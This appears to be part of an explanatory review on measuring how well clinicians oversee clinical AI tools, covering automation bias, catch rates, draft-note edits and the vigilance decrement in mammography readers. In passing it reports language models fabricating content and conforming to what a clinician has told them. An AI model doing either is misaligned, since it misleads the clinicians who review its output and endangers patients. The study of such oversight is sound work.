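# Measuring whether clinicians stay effective when they oversee AI tools over long periods

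## What clinicians are asked to do when they oversee an AI tool

Clinical AI tools analyse a patient's data and give advice to a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse. The advice may be a mark on a scan, a warning that a patient is getting worse, or a draft diagnosis. All such tools are sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard, commonly called "clinician in the loop", is for a clinician to review the output before anyone acts on it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, as Toro-Tobon notes in *Clinician in the loop* (2026).

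The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes overseeing an AI tool as a shift from making decisions to reviewing them. The clinician reads a diagnosis or message that the tool has produced, then accepts, rejects or revises it. A clinician who sees the tool's advice before deciding forms a clinician-AI team with it, and the team's final decision determines the patient's care. A final decision that differs from the AI's advice is called an override. As a safeguard, oversight depends on clinicians overriding wrong advice, including late in a long shift and after years of using the tool.

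### Three kinds of tool

An AI image reader analyses an X-ray, a scan or live video and marks areas that look abnormal. Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, a small lump, that she takes for a harmless cyst. The AI tool flags it on her image as highly suspicious for cancer, and she has to decide whether the flag is justified. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), which drew on interviews with clinicians, developers, managers and regulators in England, describes the same work on chest X-rays, where the clinician has to cross-check each area that the AI highlights. Clinicians also have to check the rest of the image, because the tool may have missed a cancer and left it unmarked.

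Finally, the endocrinologist decides whether to take a biopsy. If she accepts the tool's flag, the patient may go through a needless and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient has lost time and she may face a legal claim for the delay. The extra work and legal risk of overriding give a clinician a reason to agree with the tool that is unrelated to the nodule.

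Alert programs run in the background of the patient record, estimate a risk from its data, and send a message when the risk looks high. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, describes a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection) for patients she has examined and considers stable. She may see little more than the warning itself. Limongi wants alerts to show which variables set them off and how uncertain the estimate is, so that the nurse has something to judge. She checks the warning against the patient's condition at the bedside, then decides whether to escalate or dismiss it. Clicking to close the message counts as a decision even if she barely thought about it.

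When an AI tool sends no alert about a patient, the nurse still has to notice if that patient is getting worse. This is harder to study than her response to an alert, because she has nothing to accept or reject and the record may not show that she decided anything.

The newest kind of tool is the language model, a program that generates text and can draft a diagnosis, a clinic note or a reply to a patient. One widespread use is the ambient digital scribe, which records a consultation and turns it into a note for the clinician to approve. The note is fluent and looks professional, but *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) lists errors it may contain: invented statements, misinterpretations, omissions and small shifts in meaning. For example, the note might record that the doctor and patient agreed on a treatment they had only discussed.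 Blatant inventions are probably the easiest errors to spot. To find an omission, the clinician has to remember what the patient said, but she often checks the note after the consultation, sometimes late in the day after seeing several similar patients.

When an AI tool drafts a treatment recommendation, clinicians are expected to check it against the patient's chart. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a system that drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The dose looks plausible but may ignore a recent adjustment, a trend in the blood results or the hospital's own protocol. The physician accepts, modifies or rejects the draft, and the decision becomes final when she signs. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs in *We Can't Afford All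 These Humans* (2026) that without a doctor's signature on the note, nobody really knows how to bill for the care or whom to sue.

Some newer systems do more than advise, which makes it less clear what the clinician decides. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades clinical AI by its authority to act, from supplying information, through giving advice, to managing care autonomously. Two boundaries on this scale matter for oversight. The first is where a tool starts preparing orders that are ready to run, each of which a clinician must authorise for the particular patient. The second is where a tool may act within set limits without that approval. Beyond this point, no clinician makes a final decision on the individual case, so there is no clinician decision to compare with the tool's output. The grade applies to a particular task in a particular workflow,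 so one product can fall on both sides of a boundary.

### Terms for accuracy and error

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a tool, a clinician or a clinician-AI team tells the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients correctly flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 of them have cancer. A radiologist who recalls 8 of the 10 for further tests has a sensitivity of 80%. If she also clears 891 of the 990 healthy women, her specificity is 90%. She could raise her sensitivity simply by recalling more women, but her specificity would usually fall, so a change in one is hard to interpret without knowing the other.

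Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, so that the clinician repeats the tool's errors. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice, as the endocrinologist would if she biopsied a harmless cyst because the tool flagged it. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the tool gave no warning. Limongi describes a novice nurse who notices a patient subtly deteriorating but delays telling anyone because the system hasn't flagged anything.

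Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. A family doctor might read her first fifty AI-drafted notes line by line and skim the next five hundred. A colleague with automation bias, by contrast, might read every line, notice something odd and leave it in because the software is usually right. Both doctors could sign the same wrong note, so the note alone doesn't show whether the doctor missed the error or deferred to the software.

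A vigilance decrement is a decline in the detection of rare targets as time on a task increases. Even without AI, a radiologist reading a long batch of screening mammograms, nearly all of them normal, may miss a small cancer in the third hour that she would have caught in the first. AHRQ uses the term more loosely, for the decline in attention that develops over time when a tool rarely errs, which is closer to complacency. The distinction matters because a rest break might restore attention in the third hour without changing a habit that formed over a year.

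Alert fatigue is the growing tendency to disregard alerts after many have been unhelpful. After weeks of false alarms, Limongi's ward nurse dismisses them by reflex. She gives the tool too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the same nurse can show both, if she dismisses the alerts she gets and still feels reassured when there are none.

### Hours, years and the day the tool is gone

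These failings develop at different speeds. Some may develop over hours, within a single session. A radiologist working through a reading list, a nurse on a night shift, or a family doctor going through a stack of draft notes at the end of clinic may give the last case less attention than the first.

Over weeks to years, clinicians' reliance on a tool changes as they learn from experience how far to trust it. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct outputs may stop checking for errors. She may also learn the tool's typical mistakes, such as repeatedly marking a scan artefact as a tumour, and get better at rejecting them. Alert fatigue also develops over this period.

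Clinicians also have to work without the tool, whether during an outage or after moving to a hospital that doesn't have it. Deskilling is the decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after long reliance on automation. Aviation encountered this problem decades ago. *Flight rules for clinical AI* quotes a senior pilot who called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the coloured route on the cockpit display, because they depended on the autopilot and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. In medicine, the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that the literature rarely discussed deskilling and had not systematically evaluated it in prospective studies. Preston and colleagues point out that doctors learn to reason about patients partly by writing notes, so trainees who have only ever edited drafts may have developed less of that skill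 in the first place.

Developers most often test an AI tool by running it on past cases with known diagnoses and reporting its sensitivity and specificity. No clinician takes part, so the result cannot show what a clinician does with a wrong output. Limongi calls this measuring the wrong half of the problem. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, add that two equally accurate models can differ greatly in usefulness, because one may fail on exactly the cases that clinicians get wrong while the other catches what clinicians miss. They want hospitals to compare clinicians and the model on the same cases, with neither seeing the other's answers. This comparison shows only how many clinician errors the model could correct. Because a clinician who sees the model's answer may abandon a correct diagnosis, they would repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model.

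A single test session with clinicians is a real improvement because it measures how the clinician and the AI perform together, but it covers only one day. Participants are often new to the tool. A session of an hour or two cannot show how they perform at the end of a long shift. A day-long session could, but it would still miss the habits they have in their second year with the tool and their unaided skill once it is gone. Repeating the test a year later does not fully solve the problem, because the software, the patients and the clinicians' general experience may all have changed by then.

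### The case for human review, and the doubt

The most intuitive argument for keeping a clinician in charge is that she knows the patient. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in which the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make this argument. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and many patients have other illnesses, circumstances or goals that the clinical trials did not cover. For these patients, departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and someone has to take responsibility for doing so. Parsons and Rodman say that such ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A signature alone does not show whether a doctor did that or simply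 approved whatever appeared on the screen.

The other argument is that clinicians and machines make different errors. Amoei and colleagues contrast clinicians, who get tired and overweight diagnoses they have seen recently, with language models, which fabricate content and may change their answer when the same facts are presented in a different order. If the errors fall on different patients, each can catch the other's. Amoei and colleagues consider this plausible but far from guaranteed. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a model trained on human medical writing may have learned human patterns of error. The errors also become less independent in use, when clinicians defer to the model or the model conforms to what the clinician has told it.

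*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), an early and prominent commentary in JAMA, questions whether AI tools can be made safe by having clinicians oversee them. It argues that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable safeguard because people are apt to err, and that relying on it has real downsides. It does not propose dropping human oversight, and it suggests ways to design AI systems so that clinicians' vigilance works better. As a commentary, it does not estimate the size of the problem.

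Toro-Tobon calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably correct complex software. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, considers much of this oversight symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* provides experimental evidence that suggests physicians may find AI malfunctions hard to detect. In an interview for Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from the legal scholar Michelle Mello about whether it is fair that a physician who learned to trust an AI after it was right twenty times in a row is the one who gets sued when it goes wrong.

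In August 2026 a group that includes the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel went much further, also in JAMA, arguing that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at many cognitive tasks and that a human in the loop may make outcomes worse. The American Medical Association holds that physicians must stay in the loop, as Owens reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Wachter's view is somewhere between the two. He grants that AI working from a well-prepared set of facts will often beat doctors, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) he objects that Emanuel's group pays too little attention to what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment.

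Emanuel's argument matters for measurement even if his conclusion is wrong. A clinician who overrides a tool may be correcting a mistake or rejecting a correct answer. Counting only the errors that clinicians catch would miss the second kind of override, so a clinician who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

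## Measuring how clinicians use right and wrong advice

The simplest way to measure oversight is to sort a clinician's cases by whether the AI was right and whether she followed its advice. In yes-or-no cases, this also determines whether her final decision was right, because overriding a wrong "yes" means choosing the right "no".

Suppose two clinicians, A and B, each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is wrong in 100 of them.

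| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows the AI | Right decision: A 880, B 840 | Wrong decision: A 40, B 80 |
| Clinician overrides the AI | Wrong decision: A 20, B 60 | Right decision: A 60, B 20 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Outputs followed ÷ all cases | 92% | 92% |
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs | 60% | 20% |
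| Rate of wrongly rejected advice | Right outputs overridden ÷ all right outputs | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Final accuracy | Right decisions ÷ all cases | 94% | 86% |

A and B each overrode the tool 80 times, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would think they were equally good. But A was right in 60 of those overrides and B in only 20. The AI alone is right in 90% of cases. A's overrides raise that to 94%, while B's lower it to 86%.

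The general formula is short. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the clinician has catch rate *c* and wrongly rejects a share *r* of right advice, then

final accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) + *e* × *c*.

The clinician improves on the tool only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *r*. When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, her catch rate has to be more than nine times her rate of wrongly rejected advice. A clears that easily. But suppose the developer cuts the tool's error rate to 1% and A goes on exactly as before. In 1,000 cases she now catches 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects about 22 right outputs. Her final accuracy is 97.4%, against 99% for the tool alone. (In practice she would probably notice the improvement and override less.)

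Good tools also make the catch rate hard to estimate, because there are few errors to catch. If A catches 60 of 100 errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If she catches 6 of 10, it could be from about 26% to 88%. This is one reason researchers use planted errors, which are wrong outputs they insert on purpose.

The counts also give all errors equal weight. If 90 of the 100 wrong outputs were false alarms and 10 were missed cancers, A could reach a catch rate of 60% without catching any of the missed cancers. Drawing up separate tables for patients with and without the disease distinguishes the two kinds of error and also gives the team's sensitivity and specificity. When a case has more than two possible answers, a clinician can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, so a high catch rate no longer guarantees right decisions.

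### Separating deference from lack of skill

B's low catch rate has at least two possible explanations. She may be unable to tell that the outputs are wrong, in which case she would have made the same mistakes alone. Or she may have had the right answer and given it up for the AI's. To find out which, researchers ask for her answer before showing her the AI's output, then ask for a final decision.

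The crudest measure from this design is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the clinician switched to its answer. It counts a switch from wrong to right the same as a switch from right to wrong, so a high figure could be good or bad.

Two other measures separate these. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician took the AI's advice, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. A perfect clinician would score 100% on both.

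Suppose that B, working alone, would have been right in only 25 of the 100 cases that the AI got wrong, and that she kept her correct answer in 20 of those 25. Her relative self-reliance is 80%, and her main problem is skill. A colleague who would have been right in 80 of the 100 cases, and also kept her answer in 20, has a relative self-reliance of 25%. Both have a catch rate of 20%, but more training in radiology would do little for the colleague, because her problem is deferring to the AI.

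*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that 46 physicians gave without and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. The 64.6% figure is less certain (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). Relative self-reliance generally has this weakness because it uses only the cases in which the clinician is right and the tool is wrong, and there may be few of them.

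For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the clinician moved her estimate towards the AI's, divided by the original gap between the two. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI says 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 on this task, with a stronger pull towards the AI under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist but a mistake if the AI's estimate is far off, so researchers need to know the right answer to judge whether a given weight is appropriate.

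*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a larger set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. In all four, clinicians gave a first answer before they saw the AI's. Their final decisions agreed with the AI at almost the same rate for knee MRI scans (71%) and spinal X-rays (72%). To see how much of this agreement came from the AI, Campagner and colleagues calculated an influence index, which is the AI's agreement with the final decisions minus its agreement with the first answers, both corrected for chance agreement. The index was 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the MRI scans. Most of the MRI radiologists' agreement with the AI existed before they saw its advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they rejected its advice were about seven times the odds that they took it.

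These results are a good demonstration that clinicians can agree with an AI without being influenced by it, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. The X-ray study covered only 84 decisions, from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images. The MRI figure of zero is also odd, because when Campagner and colleagues split the readers by expertise, confidence, skill and type of AI support, every subgroup had a positive index, from 0.03 to 0.18. Three of the four studies used a simulated AI with a preset accuracy.

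A positive influence index shows that clinicians moved towards the AI, but not whether this improved their decisions. Campagner and colleagues therefore add a measure of "appropriate influence", which is the share of cases in which the clinician responded well to the advice, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The MRI radiologists scored −0.59, far worse than chance, but the definition of responding well is demanding. When the clinician and the AI both have the right answer from the start, the case counts only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who was already certain gets no credit in such a case, so a confident expert can score badly while making few mistakes. Campagner and colleagues advise against using all their measures in one study, since testing many measures in many subgroups produces false findings. For most purposes, plain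 counts of first answer, AI output and final decision are probably more useful than any index built on them.

Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output with the image, while others had to record provisional findings before seeing the output. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their findings when it disagreed with them. They took no longer over the task, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

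People who have committed to an answer seem reluctant to reconsider it. If so, a study that always asks for a first answer will understate how far clinicians follow a tool whose output is on the screen from the start. The evidence is limited because the study was small, its participants were vets, and earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Asking for a first answer also does not necessarily remove the tool's benefit. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians' accuracy improved substantially both when they diagnosed first and when they had the AI's suggestions as they worked. But a hospital that wants to know how its clinicians use a tool should test them in the order in which they actually work.

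### Comparing the clinician, the tool and the team

Researchers can avoid the problem by not asking for a first answer and instead randomizing, case by case, whether the clinician sees the AI's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to compare a human alone, an AI alone and a human with AI. Because a human makes every final decision, the design can be used even where the law forbids the AI to decide. It lets researchers estimate the average effect of the advice, but not see which individual answers the advice changed.

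In a reading study with known diagnoses, researchers can easily compare all three by scoring them on the same cases. In live care, the correct answer is often unknown. If a doctor gives a patient antibiotics for suspected sepsis and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether she would have recovered without them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

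Randomisation solves much of the problem of not knowing how many treated patients needed treatment. In a made-up trial of a sepsis alert, each group has 1,000 patients. Without the alert, doctors leave 630 patients untreated, of whom 600 stay well and 30 develop sepsis. With the alert, they leave 675 untreated, of whom 640 stay well and 35 develop sepsis. Because patients were assigned at random, about the same number in each group would have stayed well without treatment. Doctors left 40 more of these patients untreated in the alert group, so they treated about 40 fewer needlessly.

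So the alert spared 40 patients needless treatment but led doctors to miss 5 more cases of sepsis. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues multiply the number of needless treatments by a weight, then add the number of missed cases. By this measure, the alert is an improvement only if a needless treatment is more than one eighth as bad as a missed case, and most doctors would probably say it isn't. An unweighted error rate would have made the alert look like a clear success because it treats the two errors as equally bad.

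The result for the AI alone is less precise. The AI never decides a patient's care by itself in such a trial, so when the doctor treats someone the AI would have left untreated, the outcome without treatment is unknown. The method therefore gives a range of possible results, which tends to be narrow when the doctor and the AI mostly agree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested their method on bail decisions in a Wisconsin court. They found that a risk score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions and that the score alone did worse than the judge. For clinicians, the most doubtful part of the method is its assumption that advice on one case does not affect decisions on later ones. A radiologist who has used a tool for a year may have learned from it or lost some skill, and either change can affect how she reads cases without it. Her unaided results then no longer show how she would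 have performed if she had never had the tool.

Studies often don't compare the clinician and AI together with the AI alone, and this can make a poor team look good. If B is right in 80% of cases without the tool and 86% with it, a study that compares only those two figures will report that the tool improved her accuracy. But the tool on its own is right in 90% of cases, so patients would have done better with the tool alone.

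*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields and found that this pattern is common. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

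Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, again from many fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic. Still, the shortfall has persisted with more capable AI. As the formula above suggests, when a tool is right more often, the people using it have fewer errors to catch and more chances to reject a right answer.

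### Value that reliance measures miss

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies of clinical AI focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Clinicians rarely just accept or reject an output. They may follow part of a recommendation, or use the AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or discuss it with a patient. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might prompt a doctor to order a test that turns out to help. A tool can also save time without changing any decision.

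The two-by-two table does not suit every tool. It works for a question with one right answer, such as whether a scan shows a clot. But a draft note contains dozens of statements, and a doctor who corrects three errors and misses a fourth has neither followed the draft nor overridden it. Researchers can score each statement separately instead. The example of the helpful test is harder to handle because what matters there is the patient's eventual outcome, which a table of diagnoses leaves out.

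A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's errors still needs to know the catch rate. For example, a doctor who stops reading her draft notes will save a lot of time, and a study that measured only time would count this as a benefit. The saving is worth having if errors in the final notes don't rise, and researchers have to count those errors to find out. Sivaraman and colleagues also want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic settings and alongside the clinician's wider goals.

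### Reading time, clicks and edits

Hospitals usually don't know which of a tool's outputs were wrong, at least not at the time, but they can measure how clinicians handle those outputs. Software can record how long a clinician spent on a case, what she clicked on and how much of a draft she changed. These data are easy to collect and cover every case, but they are poor evidence of whether she checked anything.

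Time spent on a case does not reliably measure how closely a doctor examines the evidence, because she may also take longer when the phone rings. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a small study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, found that overall time stayed stable with the AI. But logs of on-screen activity showed that senior clinicians verified the AI's output much more actively than junior ones, a difference that was not visible in the total time. The clinicians also became more confident with the tool although their accuracy did not significantly improve, so asking them how sure they are is not a substitute for measuring how well they use its advice.

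Clicks are more informative than time, since a doctor who never opens the underlying scan can't have compared it with the AI's report. But a click doesn't prove she compared them, because she can open the scan, glance at it and learn nothing. Tracking where the mouse hovers or where the eyes rest measures attention more closely, but people can look straight at an error and not recognise it.

For draft notes, the usual measure is the share of words the clinician changed. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied edit figures for 960 of them. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of these 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. On average, individual physicians changed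 between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words.

Physicians signed one note in seven without editing it, but they may have checked many of these notes properly. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors and found nothing wrong with 68% of them, and a doctor who reads a good draft carefully has no reason to change it.

However, 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another gave an incorrect instruction about a diabetes drug. The true rate could be higher because the physicians rated drafts of their own visits, and they would neither report nor edit an error they overlooked. The published figures do not show how many of these errors remained in the final notes. Taylor and colleagues are still investigating how the edit figures relate to the ratings.

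The share of words changed is a strange way to measure safety, even if the two are related. Correcting a drug dose in a 400-word note may mean changing one word, or 0.25% of the text. A doctor who dislikes the software's prose can rewrite half the note and leave the wrong dose in.

Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that much editing is stylistic in this way. They compared 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed at the University of California, Irvine. Clinicians cut the number of everyday health terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, which looks mostly like shortening and restructuring. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 28 edited very heavily and 4 changed essentially nothing. The heavy editors did not necessarily check the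 drafts carefully, but the 4 who changed essentially nothing deserve a closer look because it is unlikely that every draft they received was perfect.

Edit figures are more useful for following one clinician over time. If she used to change 20% of each draft and now changes 2%, she may be checking less, or the software may have improved. To find out whether she still checks, someone has to see whether known errors in the drafts remain after she signs them.

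## Accuracy over a long working session

A catch rate averaged over a year can hide a decline within each working day. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the Second World War, though mostly in people who were not clinicians and did not use AI.

The research began with British aircrews who watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

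Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, known as the clock test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and the observer had to press a key whenever it made a double step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that there were 12 double steps every 20 minutes, so only about 1 step in 100 was a target. A double step was easy to see for anyone paying attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for tank crews, reports that detection still fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

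Observers who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. In another version, after an hour, observers received a telephone message urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Asking them in advance to be especially alert during a particular period made no difference.

Many later experiments confirmed the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review about sentry duty, reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into a session, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. The decline tends to be larger when targets are rare, faint or brief, and when the observer has to check a fast stream of items. MITRE's *The Watching*, another review, adds that wartime operators' performance declined most when the signal was simple. In experiments reported by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, people watched a computer display for 100 minutes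 and pressed a button when a symbol appeared or disappeared. They slowed down in every condition, but most when the screen was crowded and changes were rare. In that condition, the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds.

Breast screening has some of these features, since cancers are rare and often faint. But a mammogram is a complex image, and it stays on the screen until the reader is done.

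### Weaker discrimination or a stricter threshold

An observer may start missing targets because her discrimination has weakened, so that targets and non-targets look more alike to her. Or her threshold may have become stricter, so that she still sees the faint shadow but wants more evidence before she reports it.

Signal detection theory separately measures how well an observer distinguishes targets from non-targets and how willing she is to report a target. It assumes that every case gives her some amount of evidence for a target, and she reports one when the evidence exceeds her threshold. The evidence from targets and the evidence from non-targets each follow a bell curve. Targets give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap, so she makes some mistakes wherever she sets the threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard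 deviations. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. It is zero if she has no leaning either way and positive if she is reluctant to report.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of targets she reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets she reports. In screening, H is sensitivity and F is 1 minus specificity. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1.

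Suppose a radiologist starts her session with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Her d′ is 1.04 + 1.28 = 2.32, and her c is 0.12. Two hours later, her hit rate has fallen by 7 or 8 percentage points.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Later, with only a stricter threshold | 77% | 6% | 2.32 | 0.42 |
| Later, with only weaker discrimination | 78% | 15% | 1.80 | 0.12 |

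Hits alone don't show which change occurred, but the two changes affect patients very differently. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, clinicians with the stricter threshold would find 8 fewer cancers but recall about 400 fewer healthy women. With weaker discrimination, they would find 7 fewer cancers and recall about 500 more healthy women.

If only her threshold has moved, she can still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, and feedback on the cancers she missed might move it back. If her discrimination has weakened, rest or a shorter list would make more sense than asking her to recall more patients, because she could return to 85% hits only by accepting about 22% false alarms.

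Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes explains the laboratory results. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two 1963 papers that reached opposite conclusions. By the late 1970s, most experiments suggested a stricter threshold. Discrimination seemed to weaken mainly when people had to compare a fast stream of items with a remembered standard. In 1995, however, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found weaker discrimination in the great majority of them.

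Critics replied that many of these tasks are so easy that people give almost no false alarms. A stricter threshold then can't reduce false alarms further, so only hits fall, and the formulas give a wrongly low value for discrimination. People may also stop attending for a while, which reduces both hits and false alarms and looks like a mixture of a stricter threshold and weaker discrimination. When researchers reanalysed one large data set to allow for such lapses, the evidence for weaker discrimination disappeared. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to a stricter threshold.

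Researchers do not agree on why performance changes. See considers resource theory, which holds that a demanding task uses up attention faster than it recovers, the best supported explanation. Another theory is that people begin by expecting too many targets, learn how rare they are and become more reluctant to report one. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this theory. If it is right, some of the "decline" is a sensible adjustment, although it may still be dangerous in a job where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

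### Breast screening in England

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative clinical study, covering 1,069,566 women and 360 expert readers at 46 English screening centres. Two experts read each woman's mammograms. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 from symptoms within the next three years. The researchers could use those later diagnoses to count cancers that both readers had passed as normal.

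The readers chose their own breaks, so the researchers had to infer them from the time stamps on decisions. They counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, then repeated the analysis with minimum gaps of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes. They numbered each woman's set of mammograms by its position in the sequence after the reader's last break. The analysis used only the first reader's decisions, because in most centres the second reader could see what the first had decided.

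| Position since last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Almost half of the fall in recalls came within the first 40 women. Most readers took more than two hours to assess 200 women. Over that time, the cancer detection rate and sensitivity did not change significantly and specificity rose, so the readers became more accurate overall. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 recalls a year.

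One objection is that the women at the top of the list may have been at higher risk. The researchers could test this because their data came from a randomised trial of reading order. Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, according to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, so if both tire towards the end, the same women get two tired readers. To avoid this, the second reader in the intervention group went through the list backwards.

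Reversing the lists did not improve cancer detection, but it helped check the later analysis. Recalls fell over the session whether readers worked forwards or backwards through the list. If the fall had been due to higher-risk women being at the top, recalls would have risen for readers working backwards.

The recall rate could also have fallen because fast readers with low recall rates chose longer sessions and were the only ones left by the 200th case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within sessions of each minimum length, and recalls still fell. They also excluded cases that readers had moved from their intended place.

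The result for missed cancers is less certain than the one for recalls. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, this makes the odds about 8% lower, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher. The study is good evidence against a collapse in detection after half an hour, but it can't exclude a modest loss.

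### Breast screening in Norway

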